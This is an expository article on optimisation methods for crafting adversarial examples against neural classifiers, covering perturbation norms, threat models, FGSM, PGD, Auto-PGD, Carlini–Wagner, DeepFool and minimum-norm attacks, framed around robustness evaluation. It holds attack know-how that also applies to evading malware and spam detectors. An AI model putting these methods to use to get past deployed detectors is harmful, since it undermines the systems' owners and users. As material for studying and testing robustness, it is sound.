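# Optimisation methods for finding adversarial examples against neural classifiers

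## The search problem and the terms it needs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gives the wrong answer. For example, changing a few pixel values in a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice can make a network that recognised a cat output "bus". Malware detectors, spam filters and speech recognisers have the same weakness. Researchers have worked on defences for more than a decade, but Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that neural networks remain far less robust than human vision.

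Random noise seldom produces an adversarial example. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. People therefore search by optimisation. They define a quantity that measures how close the classifier is to a mistake, then run an algorithm that changes the input to bring the classifier closer to one. Attackers do this to get past a system, and researchers do it to measure how much change to the input a system can withstand.

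### From pixels to a label

An image classifier takes a list of numbers $x$ and returns a label. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels is a list of $d = 3{,}072$ numbers, which most software scales to lie between 0 and 1. The network passes the list through its layers and arrives at one raw number per class, the logit $z_i$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

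$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The label is the class with the largest probability, which also has the largest logit. Logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for bus give probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%, so the label is "cat". A score is any continuous number, such as a logit or a probability, that a classifier computes before it picks a label. A detector with only two classes often has a single score $g(x)$ and changes its label where $g$ crosses zero; early papers call $g$ the discriminant function.

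The margin is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, $z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i$. A negative margin means that the classifier is wrong. The cat above has a margin of 2. Multiplying every logit by a large enough constant makes a classifier look as confident as you like without changing any of its labels. Multiplying by ten, for example, brings the cat's probability to within a few billionths of 1.

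The perturbation $\delta$ is the change made to the input $x$. An untargeted search accepts any wrong label for $x + \delta$, while a targeted search requires a particular class $t$, chosen beforehand. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the untargeted search as a more efficient but often less accurate way of running a targeted search for every wrong class and keeping the result closest to $x$. The application may determine which search to use. For example, the maker of a malware detector worries about malicious files being classified as harmless, and hardly at all about the reverse.

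### How large a change is

The literature uses four norms to measure how small a change to an input is. For example, an input with four entries could be changed by the perturbation $\delta = (0.1, -0.2, 0, 0)$.

- The $\ell_0$ norm counts the entries that changed: 2. (Strictly speaking it is not a norm, but everyone calls it one.)
- The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the sizes of the changes: 0.3.
- The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance, $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.2^2}$, or about 0.22.
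- The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest single change: 0.2.

The budget, $\varepsilon$, is the size of the largest perturbation that the search may use, and it must be stated with a norm. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 photographs in ten classes, the most common budget is $8/255$ in $\ell_\infty$, which lets each of the 3,072 entries move by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. A perturbation that moves every entry by the full 8 steps has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 1.7 and an $\ell_1$ norm of about 96. Conventions can also differ within one norm. In $\ell_0$, Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once however many of its channels change, while other authors count each changed channel, so a pixel altered in all three channels can have size 1 or 3.

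None of these norms matches human perception well, and some problems call for something else. Carlini and colleagues suggest $\ell_0$ for inputs made of binary features. For malware, they note that the size of the change may not matter as long as the altered program still does its harm. They defend the norms because a model that fails against small $\ell_p$ perturbations will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks, though resisting small perturbations doesn't guarantee that a model will resist other attacks.

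The perturbed input must also be valid. For images this gives the box constraint, $0 \le x_i + \delta_i \le 1$ for every entry, since no pixel can be darker than black or brighter than white. Other data have other limits, such as features that an attacker can increase but never decrease. Most searches enforce the limits by projection, which moves a point outside the allowed set to the nearest point in it. For the box, this means clipping each entry to the range from 0 to 1. Pixel values in stored images must also be whole numbers from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner solve the continuous problem and round afterwards, and they warn that rounding can undo a very small perturbation.

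### What the searcher can see

The searcher's level of access to the classifier determines which algorithms can run. The taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes three cases. With white-box access, the searcher knows everything about the classifier, including its architecture and weights, and can compute exact derivatives of any score. In a score-based attack, the searcher submits inputs, receives probabilities or logits, and can estimate derivatives by trying nearby points. In a decision-based attack, the searcher sees only the final label. The label changes only at the boundaries between classes, so small trial steps usually reveal nothing.

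A searcher with little access to the target model can also train a surrogate model to stand in for it, use full access to the surrogate to search for adversarial examples, and then try them on the target. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) lists these transfer attacks as a separate category because they rely on knowledge of the training data instead of the model.

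Robustness tests should normally assume that the attacker has full access to the model. Carlini and colleagues base this on Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. They add that a model robust against a fully informed attacker is also robust against a less informed one, but not necessarily vice versa. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says that in any credible test the attacker should at least know the architecture and training algorithm and be able to query the model.

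### Three ways to pose the problem

The budget form fixes the size of the perturbation and asks for the worst the classifier can do:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon,\;\; x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

Here $L$ is a loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse on the true class $y$. This form tests whether the classifier gets any point within $\varepsilon$ of the input wrong. It also favours points well past the decision boundary over points that barely cross it. That suits an attacker, because a detector's owner can block a sample that barely crosses the boundary with a small change to the threshold.

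The search aims to make the label wrong, but whether the label is wrong is a step function from 0 to 1 with no slope to follow, so every search uses a smoother function instead. Croce and Hein (2020) give the two most common choices in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise in training, is $-\log p_y$. The margin loss, $\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$, is the margin with its sign reversed, so it is positive exactly when the label is wrong.

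With three or more classes, no single value of the cross-entropy loss separates correct labels from wrong ones. Suppose that at one point the true class has probability 0.45 and two others have 0.275 each. The loss is 0.80 and the label is correct. At another point the true class has 0.48 and a single rival has 0.52, so the loss is lower, 0.73, but the label is wrong. A search that maximises cross-entropy selects the first point over the second and so fails to return an adversarial example. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) traces part of the overestimation of robustness to this mismatch between the loss that common attacks maximise and the classification error they are meant to cause.

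The distance form turns the problem round and asks for the smallest perturbation that works:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_i z_i(x+\delta) \neq y,\;\; x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

For a targeted search, the condition becomes $\arg\max_i z_i(x+\delta) = t$. The answer is the distance from the input to the nearest mistake. One run covers every budget, because an input that breaks at distance 0.02 counts as broken for all budgets of 0.02 or more. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use this to plot robust accuracy as a curve over $\varepsilon$. They prefer the curve to a figure at one budget because the curves of two models can cross, and then which model looks better depends on the budget.

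The condition on the label makes the distance form awkward to solve directly. The weighted form moves it into the objective:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

where $f$ is positive while the classifier is still right and falls to zero or below once it is wrong. On its own this answers a question few people ask: which perturbation is the best bargain when a unit of $f$ costs $c$ units of distance? Its use is as a route to the distance form. The searcher solves it for several values of $c$ and keeps the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier. Carlini and Wagner call the two forms equivalent, in the sense that some $c$ gives both the same solution. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, are more careful and expect an exact answer only for convex losses, which neural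 networks do not have. They also attach $c$ to the distance instead of the loss, so a large $c$ in their paper corresponds to a small one in Carlini and Wagner's.

A linear classifier with a two-entry input and no box constraint illustrates the three forms. Suppose its margin is 2 at the starting point and falls by 3 for each unit added to the first entry and by 4 for each unit added to the second. The steepest direction lowers the margin by $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$ per unit of $\ell_2$ distance, so the distance form gives $2/5 = 0.4$. The budget form gives "no" for $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and "yes" for $\varepsilon = 0.5$. In the weighted form, with $f$ equal to the margin until it reaches zero, each unit of distance in that direction adds 1 to the objective through the distance term and subtracts $5c$ through the $f$ term. The best perturbation is therefore zero for any $c$ below 0.2 and reaches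 the boundary for any $c$ above 0.2. In $\ell_\infty$ both entries can change by the full distance, so the margin falls by 7 per unit and the nearest mistake is $2/7 \approx 0.29$ away. No such formulas exist for a deep network, so the search has to proceed step by step.

### Slope, curvature and three families of method

Near the current input, a second-order Taylor expansion approximates the loss:

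$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \nabla L(x)^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H(x)\,\delta$$

The gradient $\nabla L(x)$ is a list of $d$ slopes, one for each entry of the input. One forward and one backward pass through the network compute all of them. The Hessian $H(x)$ is a $d \times d$ table of second derivatives, which record how each slope changes as each entry changes. For a unit vector $u$, $u^{\top} H(x) u$ is the curvature of the loss along $u$. Where this curvature is near zero, the loss is almost linear along $u$, and the gradient predicts its change well for some distance.

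Where the curvature is large, the gradient predicts the change in loss accurately only for very short steps. Suppose the loss rises with slope 2 in some direction and has curvature $-10$. For a step of length 0.4, the gradient alone predicts a gain of 0.8, but the full expansion predicts $2(0.4) - 5(0.4)^2 = 0$, and the best step has length 0.2. The families of methods handle this differently, mainly in how much of the expansion they compute.

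Gradient methods keep the slope term and drop the curvature term. Each step takes little compute, but a linear approximation has no maximum, so a fixed setting, a schedule or the boundary of the perturbation budget must determine the step length.

Quasi-Newton methods estimate the curvature from gradients they have already computed. If the input moves by $s$ and the gradient changes by $q$, then $Hs \approx q$, and each step gives one more such equation. BFGS, named after Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno, builds a full $d \times d$ estimate of $H$ from these equations. L-BFGS, the limited-memory version, stores only the last few pairs of $s$ and $q$.

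Second-order methods use the Hessian. Newton's method solves $H\delta = -\nabla L$ and moves to the point where the quadratic approximation has zero gradient. That point is a peak only if the loss curves downwards in every direction, so practical versions need safeguards. They also need to avoid forming the full Hessian, which has about 9.4 million entries for a CIFAR-10 image and 22.7 billion for a 224 by 224 colour image. A Hessian-vector product, the Hessian times a chosen vector, takes about as much computation as one extra gradient and doesn't require the full matrix.

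The labels are not uniform across the literature, and some papers file L-BFGS under second-order methods although it never touches a second derivative.

Two papers from 2013 started the modern work. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (posted online in 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues stated the budget form for two-class detectors, listed gradient descent, Newton's method, BFGS and L-BFGS as possible methods, and used gradient descent without justifying the choice. Szegedy and colleagues stated the distance form for image networks, approached it through the weighted form, and used a version of L-BFGS that handles the box constraint. They also coined the term "adversarial examples". NIST treats the two as independent discoveries and traces the idea back to 2004 work on linear spam filters.

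### Why a failed search proves nothing

Robust accuracy at a budget $\varepsilon$ is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within $\varepsilon$, including no perturbation. An evaluation cannot try every perturbation, so it reports the share of inputs for which its search found no adversarial example. This figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because the search may have missed adversarial examples that exist. When the search does find one, anyone can confirm it by feeding the perturbed image to the classifier and reading the label. Some evaluations instead report the distance to the nearest adversarial example found, which is never shorter than the distance to the nearest one that exists, so under either measure a weaker optimiser makes the classifier look more robust.

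A search can miss adversarial examples that exist. The loss of a deep network is not convex, so the search can stop at a point that is the best in its neighbourhood but far from the best within the budget. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, warn that descent can end in a flat region, away from any real data, without changing the label. The classifier can also cause the failure through gradient masking, which makes its gradients useless to the search but leaves the adversarial examples in place. Slowing the search does not make a classifier more robust either. *Obfuscated Gradients* observes that if two models are otherwise equally robust, the one that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than the one that takes one second.

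A high robust accuracy may reflect a strong model or a weak attack, and Scionis and colleagues stress that the figure alone is not enough to determine which. Adding a second, different search can improve the measurement. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 images right, and a first search breaks 350 of those, for a robust accuracy of 55%. A second search breaks only 300, but 60 of them are images that the first one missed. Together they break 410, so the robust accuracy drops to 49%, even though the second search was the weaker of the two. The true value could still be 49%, or it could be 5%. Ruling out the lower number requires a mathematical proof that no adversarial example exists within the budget, and Carlini and colleagues judged in 2019 that such proofs were often intractable even for networks of modest size.

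## Gradient methods: one step, repeated steps and adaptive steps

Each step of a gradient method needs a direction and a length. The best direction depends on the norm that measures the budget, so the most widely used attacks follow the sign of the gradient instead of the gradient.

### The steepest step under each norm

If $g$ is the gradient of the loss at the current input, a small perturbation $\delta$ changes the loss by about $g^{\top}\delta = \sum_i g_i\delta_i$. The steepest step is the $\delta$ of size at most $\varepsilon$ that maximises this sum.

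In $\ell_\infty$, each entry can move by up to $\varepsilon$ independently of the others, so each term $g_i\delta_i$ of the sum can be maximised separately. The term is largest when $\delta_i$ has size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as $g_i$, however small $g_i$ is. The steepest step is therefore $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, which depends only on the signs of the slopes and raises the loss by $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$, or $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$.

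Under an $\ell_2$ constraint, the best step changes each entry in proportion to its slope. The step is $\varepsilon g/\|g\|_2$ and the gain is $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$. Under an $\ell_1$ constraint, the best step changes only the entry with the steepest slope, for a gain of $\varepsilon\max_i|g_i|$. In general, the best step under an $\ell_p$ constraint gives a gain of $\varepsilon\|g\|_q$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The $q$-norm is called the dual of the $p$-norm.

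For a linear score with weights $w$, the distance to the decision boundary is the score divided by $\|w\|_q$. In the earlier linear example the score was 2 and the slopes had sizes 3 and 4. With weights (3, 4), the search moves against them:

| Norm | Distance to the boundary | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 2/4 = 0.5 | (0, −0.5) |
| $\ell_2$ | 2/5 = 0.4 | (−0.24, −0.32) |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 2/7 ≈ 0.286 | (−0.286, −0.286) |

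The $\ell_2$ perturbation changes the second entry by 0.32, which exceeds an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3, while the $\ell_\infty$ perturbation stays within it. A search that uses the step for the wrong norm can therefore miss an adversarial example even on a linear classifier.

The difference between the effects of a sign step and a random step on a linear score grows with the number of input entries. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out that if $n$ weights have average size $m$, the sign step changes the score by $\varepsilon m n$. For a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 8/255, that is about $96m$. If the weights all have the same size, random changes of plus or minus $\varepsilon$ mostly cancel and typically move the score by only $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$, or about $1.7m$. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples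 don't require unusual nonlinearity, since a linear model with enough inputs has them too.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The same paper turned the argument into an attack that costs one gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the training loss at the original image and spends the whole budget at once:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

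A targeted version subtracts the sign of the gradient of the target class's loss instead. For logistic regression, where the score is linear, FGSM finds the worst perturbation in the budget exactly. A logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% of them wrong at $\varepsilon = 0.25$. On deeper networks the step is only an approximation, but it worked well on the undefended networks of 2014. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed images at the same budget, with an average confidence of 97.6%. (A budget of 0.25 is less drastic than it sounds, because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white and people can still read the digits.)

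Goodfellow and colleagues mainly wanted a fast attack, because adversarial training, which feeds a network adversarial examples while it learns, needs new ones as the weights change. The earlier L-BFGS attack was too slow to supply them.

FGSM can fail when the gradient at the starting point is a poor guide to how the loss changes across the rest of the perturbation budget. If the loss rises and then falls, a full-length step can overshoot the adversarial region. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, found datasets on which FGSM could not fool the network on every image even with a very large $\varepsilon$. Relying on FGSM in training is worse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained networks on FGSM examples with large budgets, and the networks learned to handle that narrow set of perturbations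 but gained no robustness to multi-step attacks.

### Repeated steps with projection

The obvious repair is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio did this with FGSM, and Mądry and colleagues made the version with a random start the standard test of robustness under the name projected gradient descent (PGD). With an $\ell_\infty$ budget it runs as follows:

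1. Pick a random point within $\varepsilon$ of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every entry by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction of its slope's sign.
4. Clip every entry to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value, then to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Go back to step 2 until the steps run out.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection in step 4:

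$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y))\big)$$

Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50, the budget is 0.03 and the step size is 0.01. If its slope stays positive, the pixel reaches 0.53 after three steps and projection keeps it there. If the slope turns negative after other pixels change, later steps move the pixel back down, a correction FGSM can't make because it takes only one step.

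The name "projected gradient descent" is slightly misleading, because the attack increases the loss and steps along the sign of the gradient, whereas textbook projected gradient methods step along the raw gradient. Mądry and colleagues explain that using the sign makes the step size easier to choose. A step of 0.01 moves each pixel by 0.01 whether the gradient is large or tiny, while a raw gradient step might barely change a confidently classified image. For an $\ell_2$ budget, the usual step is $\alpha g/\|g\|_2$, and projection shrinks any perturbation longer than $\varepsilon$ back to length $\varepsilon$.

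Some implementations set $\alpha$ to $\varepsilon$ divided by the number of steps, so the search can never leave the budget and needs no projection. But a pixel whose first step goes the wrong way can then no longer reach the opposite edge of the budget, as it could with a larger $\alpha$ and projection.

Repeated steps reduce the accuracy of adversarially trained networks clearly more than a single step does. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy at a budget of 8/255 was 56.1% under the single step of FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20.

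### Restarts

Because the loss has many local maxima, a second run from another random point can succeed where the first failed. An image counts as broken if any run breaks it. Mądry and colleagues varied both the number of steps and the number of starts on their MNIST network, at a budget of 0.3:

| | 1 start | 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 steps | 91.8% | 89.3% |

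Running 20 starts of 40 steps takes 800 gradients per image, eight times as many as one start of 100 steps, and lowers accuracy by a further 1.4 points. But restarts sometimes reveal much more than extra steps from one start. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy under attack fell only from 57.4% to 57.2% when the attack was extended to 100 steps. An outside evaluator, Marius Mosbach, then ran 100 steps from each of 1,000 random starts on 1,000 test images, using 100,000 gradients per image, and lowered accuracy to 52.9%.

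Adding random starts to a PGD attack can raise its success rate without changing which of two models looks more fragile. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) repeated its PGD tests of image transformers with three random starts per input. The attack's success rate rose on all four datasets, but the same models still looked more fragile.

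Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019), in *WITCHcraft*, tried to explore the search space with less computation by keeping a single run and drawing the step size at random. They report better results than ordinary PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with no extra computation. If randomising the step size helps, the fixed step size was probably a poor choice.

### A step size that adjusts itself

With large steps, an attack crosses the allowed set quickly but cannot converge to a maximum. Small steps let it converge, but only to the nearest maximum. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size the loss levels off after a few iterations unless the step is extremely small, and that such small steps give no better final result. The number of iterations is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength. Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with large steps and shortens them when progress stalls.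 The user chooses only the number of iterations.

The update adds momentum, which carries over part of the previous move. APGD first computes an ordinary projected step to a point $z^{(k+1)}$, then blends it with the last move:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\big(x^{(k)} + 0.75\,(z^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}) + 0.25\,(x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)})\big)$$

Momentum damps zigzags. If a slope keeps changing sign, successive moves partly cancel, and if it keeps its sign they add up.

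The first step size is $2\varepsilon$, the full width of the $\ell_\infty$ budget. The algorithm reviews it at checkpoints that get closer together as the run goes on. In a run of 100 iterations they fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint APGD halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. At iteration 22, this means 16 or fewer of the 22 steps.
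- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found so far has not improved since then. This catches a search that is going round in circles.

After halving the step size, the search restarts from the best point it has found, because short steps are only useful near a good candidate and the current point may have moved away from one.

The practical advantage of APGD is that nobody has to tune it. Croce and Hein compared it with six versions of PGD (with and without momentum, at three step sizes) on 43 defended models. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with the cross-entropy loss and on 37 with the margin loss. Where it did worse, the best fixed step size was mostly the extreme $2\varepsilon$, on defences that mask their gradients. The average gain was modest. With cross-entropy, the best fixed setting left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%, against 54.00%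 for APGD. Changing to the margin loss lowered both figures by more than four points, so on these models the choice of loss, which a later section covers, mattered more than the step rule.

AutoAttack, the test suite from the same paper, runs four attacks: APGD with each of two losses, a minimum-distance attack, and a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds.

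### A separate scale for each entry

APGD uses one step size for the whole image, whereas Adam, an optimiser often used to train neural networks, in effect uses a separate one for each entry. Adam keeps running averages $m_i$ of each entry's slope and $v_i$ of the slope's square, and moves the entry by $\alpha\, m_i/\sqrt{v_i}$. If the slope stays constant, the ratio is 1 or −1 and Adam takes a sign step. If the slope keeps changing sign, $m_i$ shrinks while $v_i$ does not, so the entry moves less at each step.

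The sign of a gradient entry is the entry divided by the square root of its own square, so PGD already scales each entry separately, but it uses only the latest gradient. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) use this relation to question the sign step in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*. They object that sign steps can fail to converge even on simple convex problems.

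Steps that use only the sign of each gradient entry can fail to reach a minimum. For example, suppose we minimise $|a-b| + 0.1\,|a+b|$, whose lowest value is 0 at the origin, starting from (1.5, 0.5) and changing each entry by 0.3 per step. The first term is so much steeper that it determines both signs, so every step moves $a$ and $b$ by equal and opposite amounts. The sum $a+b$ stays at 2, and the function never falls below 0.2. Steps that use the raw gradient lower the sum a little each time.

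The proposed attack, AdaMI, modifies MI-FGSM, a popular attack that accumulates past gradients and steps along the sign of the total:

$$m^{(k+1)} = \mu\, m^{(k)} + \frac{\nabla L(x^{(k)})}{\|\nabla L(x^{(k)})\|_1}, \qquad x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(m^{(k+1)})\big)$$

AdaMI divides each entry $m_i$ of the accumulated momentum by $\sqrt{v_i}$ instead of taking its sign, where $v_i$ is a running average of $m_i^2$. Adam, by contrast, averages the squared gradients. The "adaptive matrix" in the paper's title is the diagonal matrix of the averages $v_i$. If the running average keeps only the latest value, AdaMI reduces to MI-FGSM.

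Tao and colleagues prove that when the loss is concave, the average of the points AdaMI visits approaches the maximum, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. The proof is of limited use for attacks on real networks because their losses are not concave, although Tao and colleagues argue that concavity is a fair assumption within a small budget. The algorithm also returns the last point it reaches instead of the average.

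The experiments attacked an undefended ResNet-34 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and ten steps. With full access, PGD fooled the network on 98.7% of the images, a version scaled by accumulated gradients on 99.8%, and MI-FGSM and AdaMI both on 100%. These rates left little room for improvement, so the paper concentrates on transfer to other networks. Success rose from 36.8% with MI-FGSM to 38.4% with AdaMI on Inception-v3, from 47.2% to 51.5% on DenseNet-121, and from 26.0% to 28.0% on the Swin-T transformer. Run time rose from 20.9 to 23.8 seconds. The perturbations also became easier to detect by one statistical measure of image quality, which worsened from 30.3 to 34.6.

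The gains are small, and Tao and colleagues chose AdaMI's averaging parameter by a grid search that took transfer success into account, while the rival attacks kept their standard settings. The tables do not show that someone measuring robustness with full access to the network would miss adversarial examples by using the sign step. A full-access test on adversarially trained networks would be more informative, because PGD fails on many images there.

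### Minimum distance: the Carlini–Wagner attack

All these attacks fix the perturbation budget. Carlini and Wagner's attack instead searches for the smallest $\ell_2$ perturbation that produces a chosen target class, by solving the weighted form for several values of the weight $c$.

The first problem is the box constraint. Clipping after each step interferes with optimisers that have momentum, because the point moves without the optimiser's stored averages taking account of it. Clipping inside the objective has a different fault: an entry pushed far above 1 has zero slope, so the search cannot tell that it should come back. Carlini and Wagner instead write each pixel as

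$$x'_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w_i) + 1)$$

and search over $w$. The hyperbolic tangent always lies between −1 and 1, so every $w$ gives a valid image and the optimiser needs no constraint at all. The objective becomes

$$\min_w\; \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c\cdot\max\big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\big)$$

With $\kappa = 0$, the second term stops falling once the target class leads, and from then on only the distance matters. A larger $\kappa$ pushes the optimisation towards a more confident misclassification, which helps the adversarial example transfer to other models.

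The second problem is choosing the weight $c$. If $c$ is too large, the first steps move towards the target class by the easiest route and ignore the distance. On MNIST the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1, and with $c$ above 1 it always succeeded but found larger perturbations. Carlini and Wagner therefore run a binary search for the smallest $c$ that works. In their comparison of objectives they used 20 rounds of search with 10,000 Adam steps each, or 200,000 gradients for one image and one target. Most of these steps usually improved the result little, since Adam came within 5% of its final result in 1,000 steps in 92% of cases. Plain gradient descent and descent with momentum found equally good solutions but took substantially longer.

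The change of variable is well known but has little advantage over ordinary projection. With the best objective, the average $\ell_2$ perturbation on MNIST was 3.47 with the hyperbolic tangent, 3.41 with projection and 4.11 with clipping inside the objective. The change of variable also slows the search near the ends of the pixel range, because the slope of a pixel with respect to $w_i$ is $2x'_i(1-x'_i)$, which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel but only 0.02 for one at 0.99.

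Carlini and Wagner also restart the search from random points around the original image, no further away than the closest adversarial example found so far, to reduce the risk of stopping at a poor local minimum. Defensive distillation, a training method, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the full attack fooled networks trained this way on every image they tried.

### DeepFool and NewtonFool: Newton's method for roots

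DeepFool reaches the boundary much faster by using the formula for a linear classifier over and over. For a two-class score $g(x)$, it pretends that the score is linear around the current point and jumps to where the linear version crosses zero:

$$x^{(k+1)} = x^{(k)} - \frac{g(x^{(k)})}{\|\nabla g(x^{(k)})\|_2^2}\,\nabla g(x^{(k)})$$

On the linear example with weights (3, 4) and a score of 2, DeepFool's first step has length 2/5 and lands on the boundary. A network's score is nonlinear, so DeepFool repeats the step until the label changes, then lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary. With several classes, it estimates the distance to the boundary with each rival class as the gap between the rival's score and the original class's score, divided by the norm of the difference between their gradients. It then steps towards the nearest boundary. For an $\ell_\infty$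 perturbation, the step follows the sign of the gradient difference, and its length is the score gap divided by the $\ell_1$ norm of that difference.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues identify the two-class version as Newton's method for solving equations, which is easily confused with Newton's method for optimisation. In one dimension, the first method finds a root of $g$ by replacing $x$ with $x - g/g'$. The second finds a maximum or minimum of $g$ by replacing $x$ with $x - g'/g''$, so it needs curvature, unlike the first.

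Newton's method for root-finding and Newton's method for optimisation can even move in opposite directions. Take the score $g(x) = 4 - x^2$, which is positive between −2 and 2, and start at $x = 1$. Root-finding jumps to $1 + 3/2 = 2.5$, which is across the boundary. Optimisation jumps to 0, where the score, and so the classifier's confidence in the original label, is highest. DeepFool is therefore a gradient method, and the paper that introduced it also describes it as gradient descent with a step size that adapts at each iteration.

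DeepFool is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, so its answer is only an upper bound. In the same example, it stops at 2.5, a distance of 1.5 from the start, although the boundary is only 1 away. In practice it needed fewer than three iterations on average, and its $\ell_2$ perturbations were about five times smaller than FGSM's. That comparison favours DeepFool, because FGSM is designed for $\ell_\infty$ and the test used one $\varepsilon$ for all images, set high enough to fool the network on 90% of them. Measured in $\ell_\infty$ on four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, DeepFool's perturbations were about two to three times smaller than FGSM's.

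*Objective Metrics and Gradient Descent Algorithms for Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Jang, Wu and Jha, 2017) presents NewtonFool, which applies root-finding to the softmax probability $p$ of the current class. With $C$ classes, the label must change once $p$ falls below $1/C$, because some other class then has a higher probability. The shortest step that lowers a linear approximation of $p$ by an amount $s$ is $-s\,\nabla p/\|\nabla p\|_2^2$. NewtonFool sets $s = p - 1/C$, but limits the step's length to a set fraction $\eta$ of the image's $\ell_2$ norm. For example, let $p = 0.9$ with ten classes, a gradient of norm 2, an image of norm 10 and $\eta = 0.01$. Lowering $p$ by the full 0.8 would need a step of length 0.4, so the step is capped at 0.1.

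Jang and colleagues remark that NewtonFool is just gradient descent with a particular step size. It uses the gradient for one class, while DeepFool uses the gradients for all of them, and it ran up to 49 times faster than DeepFool in tests on MNIST and a set of traffic signs with 43 classes. It succeeded on all 6,200 images they tried, but the networks were small and undefended. They also suggest that NewtonFool converges quickly near a solution, as Newton's method does, but they call this argument heuristic.

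### Later minimum-distance attacks

The Carlini–Wagner attack is accurate but slow. DeepFool is faster, but it stops the first time it crosses the decision boundary. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduces the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), which aims to be both accurate and fast. FMN runs PGD within a perturbation budget that changes at every step, alternating between updating the perturbation and updating the budget.

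The first update sets the budget. Until the attack finds an adversarial example, the budget is the current perturbation's size plus an estimate of the distance to the boundary. The attack computes this estimate as DeepFool does, by dividing the margin by the dual norm of the margin's gradient. After the first success, it multiplies the budget by $1-\gamma$ whenever the current point is adversarial and by $1+\gamma$ whenever it is not. With $\gamma = 0.05$, a budget of 0.4 would shrink to 0.38 after a success and then grow to 0.399 after a failure. The point therefore crosses the boundary repeatedly while moving along it towards the original image, and it moves less far past the boundary each time because $\gamma$ shrinks over the run.

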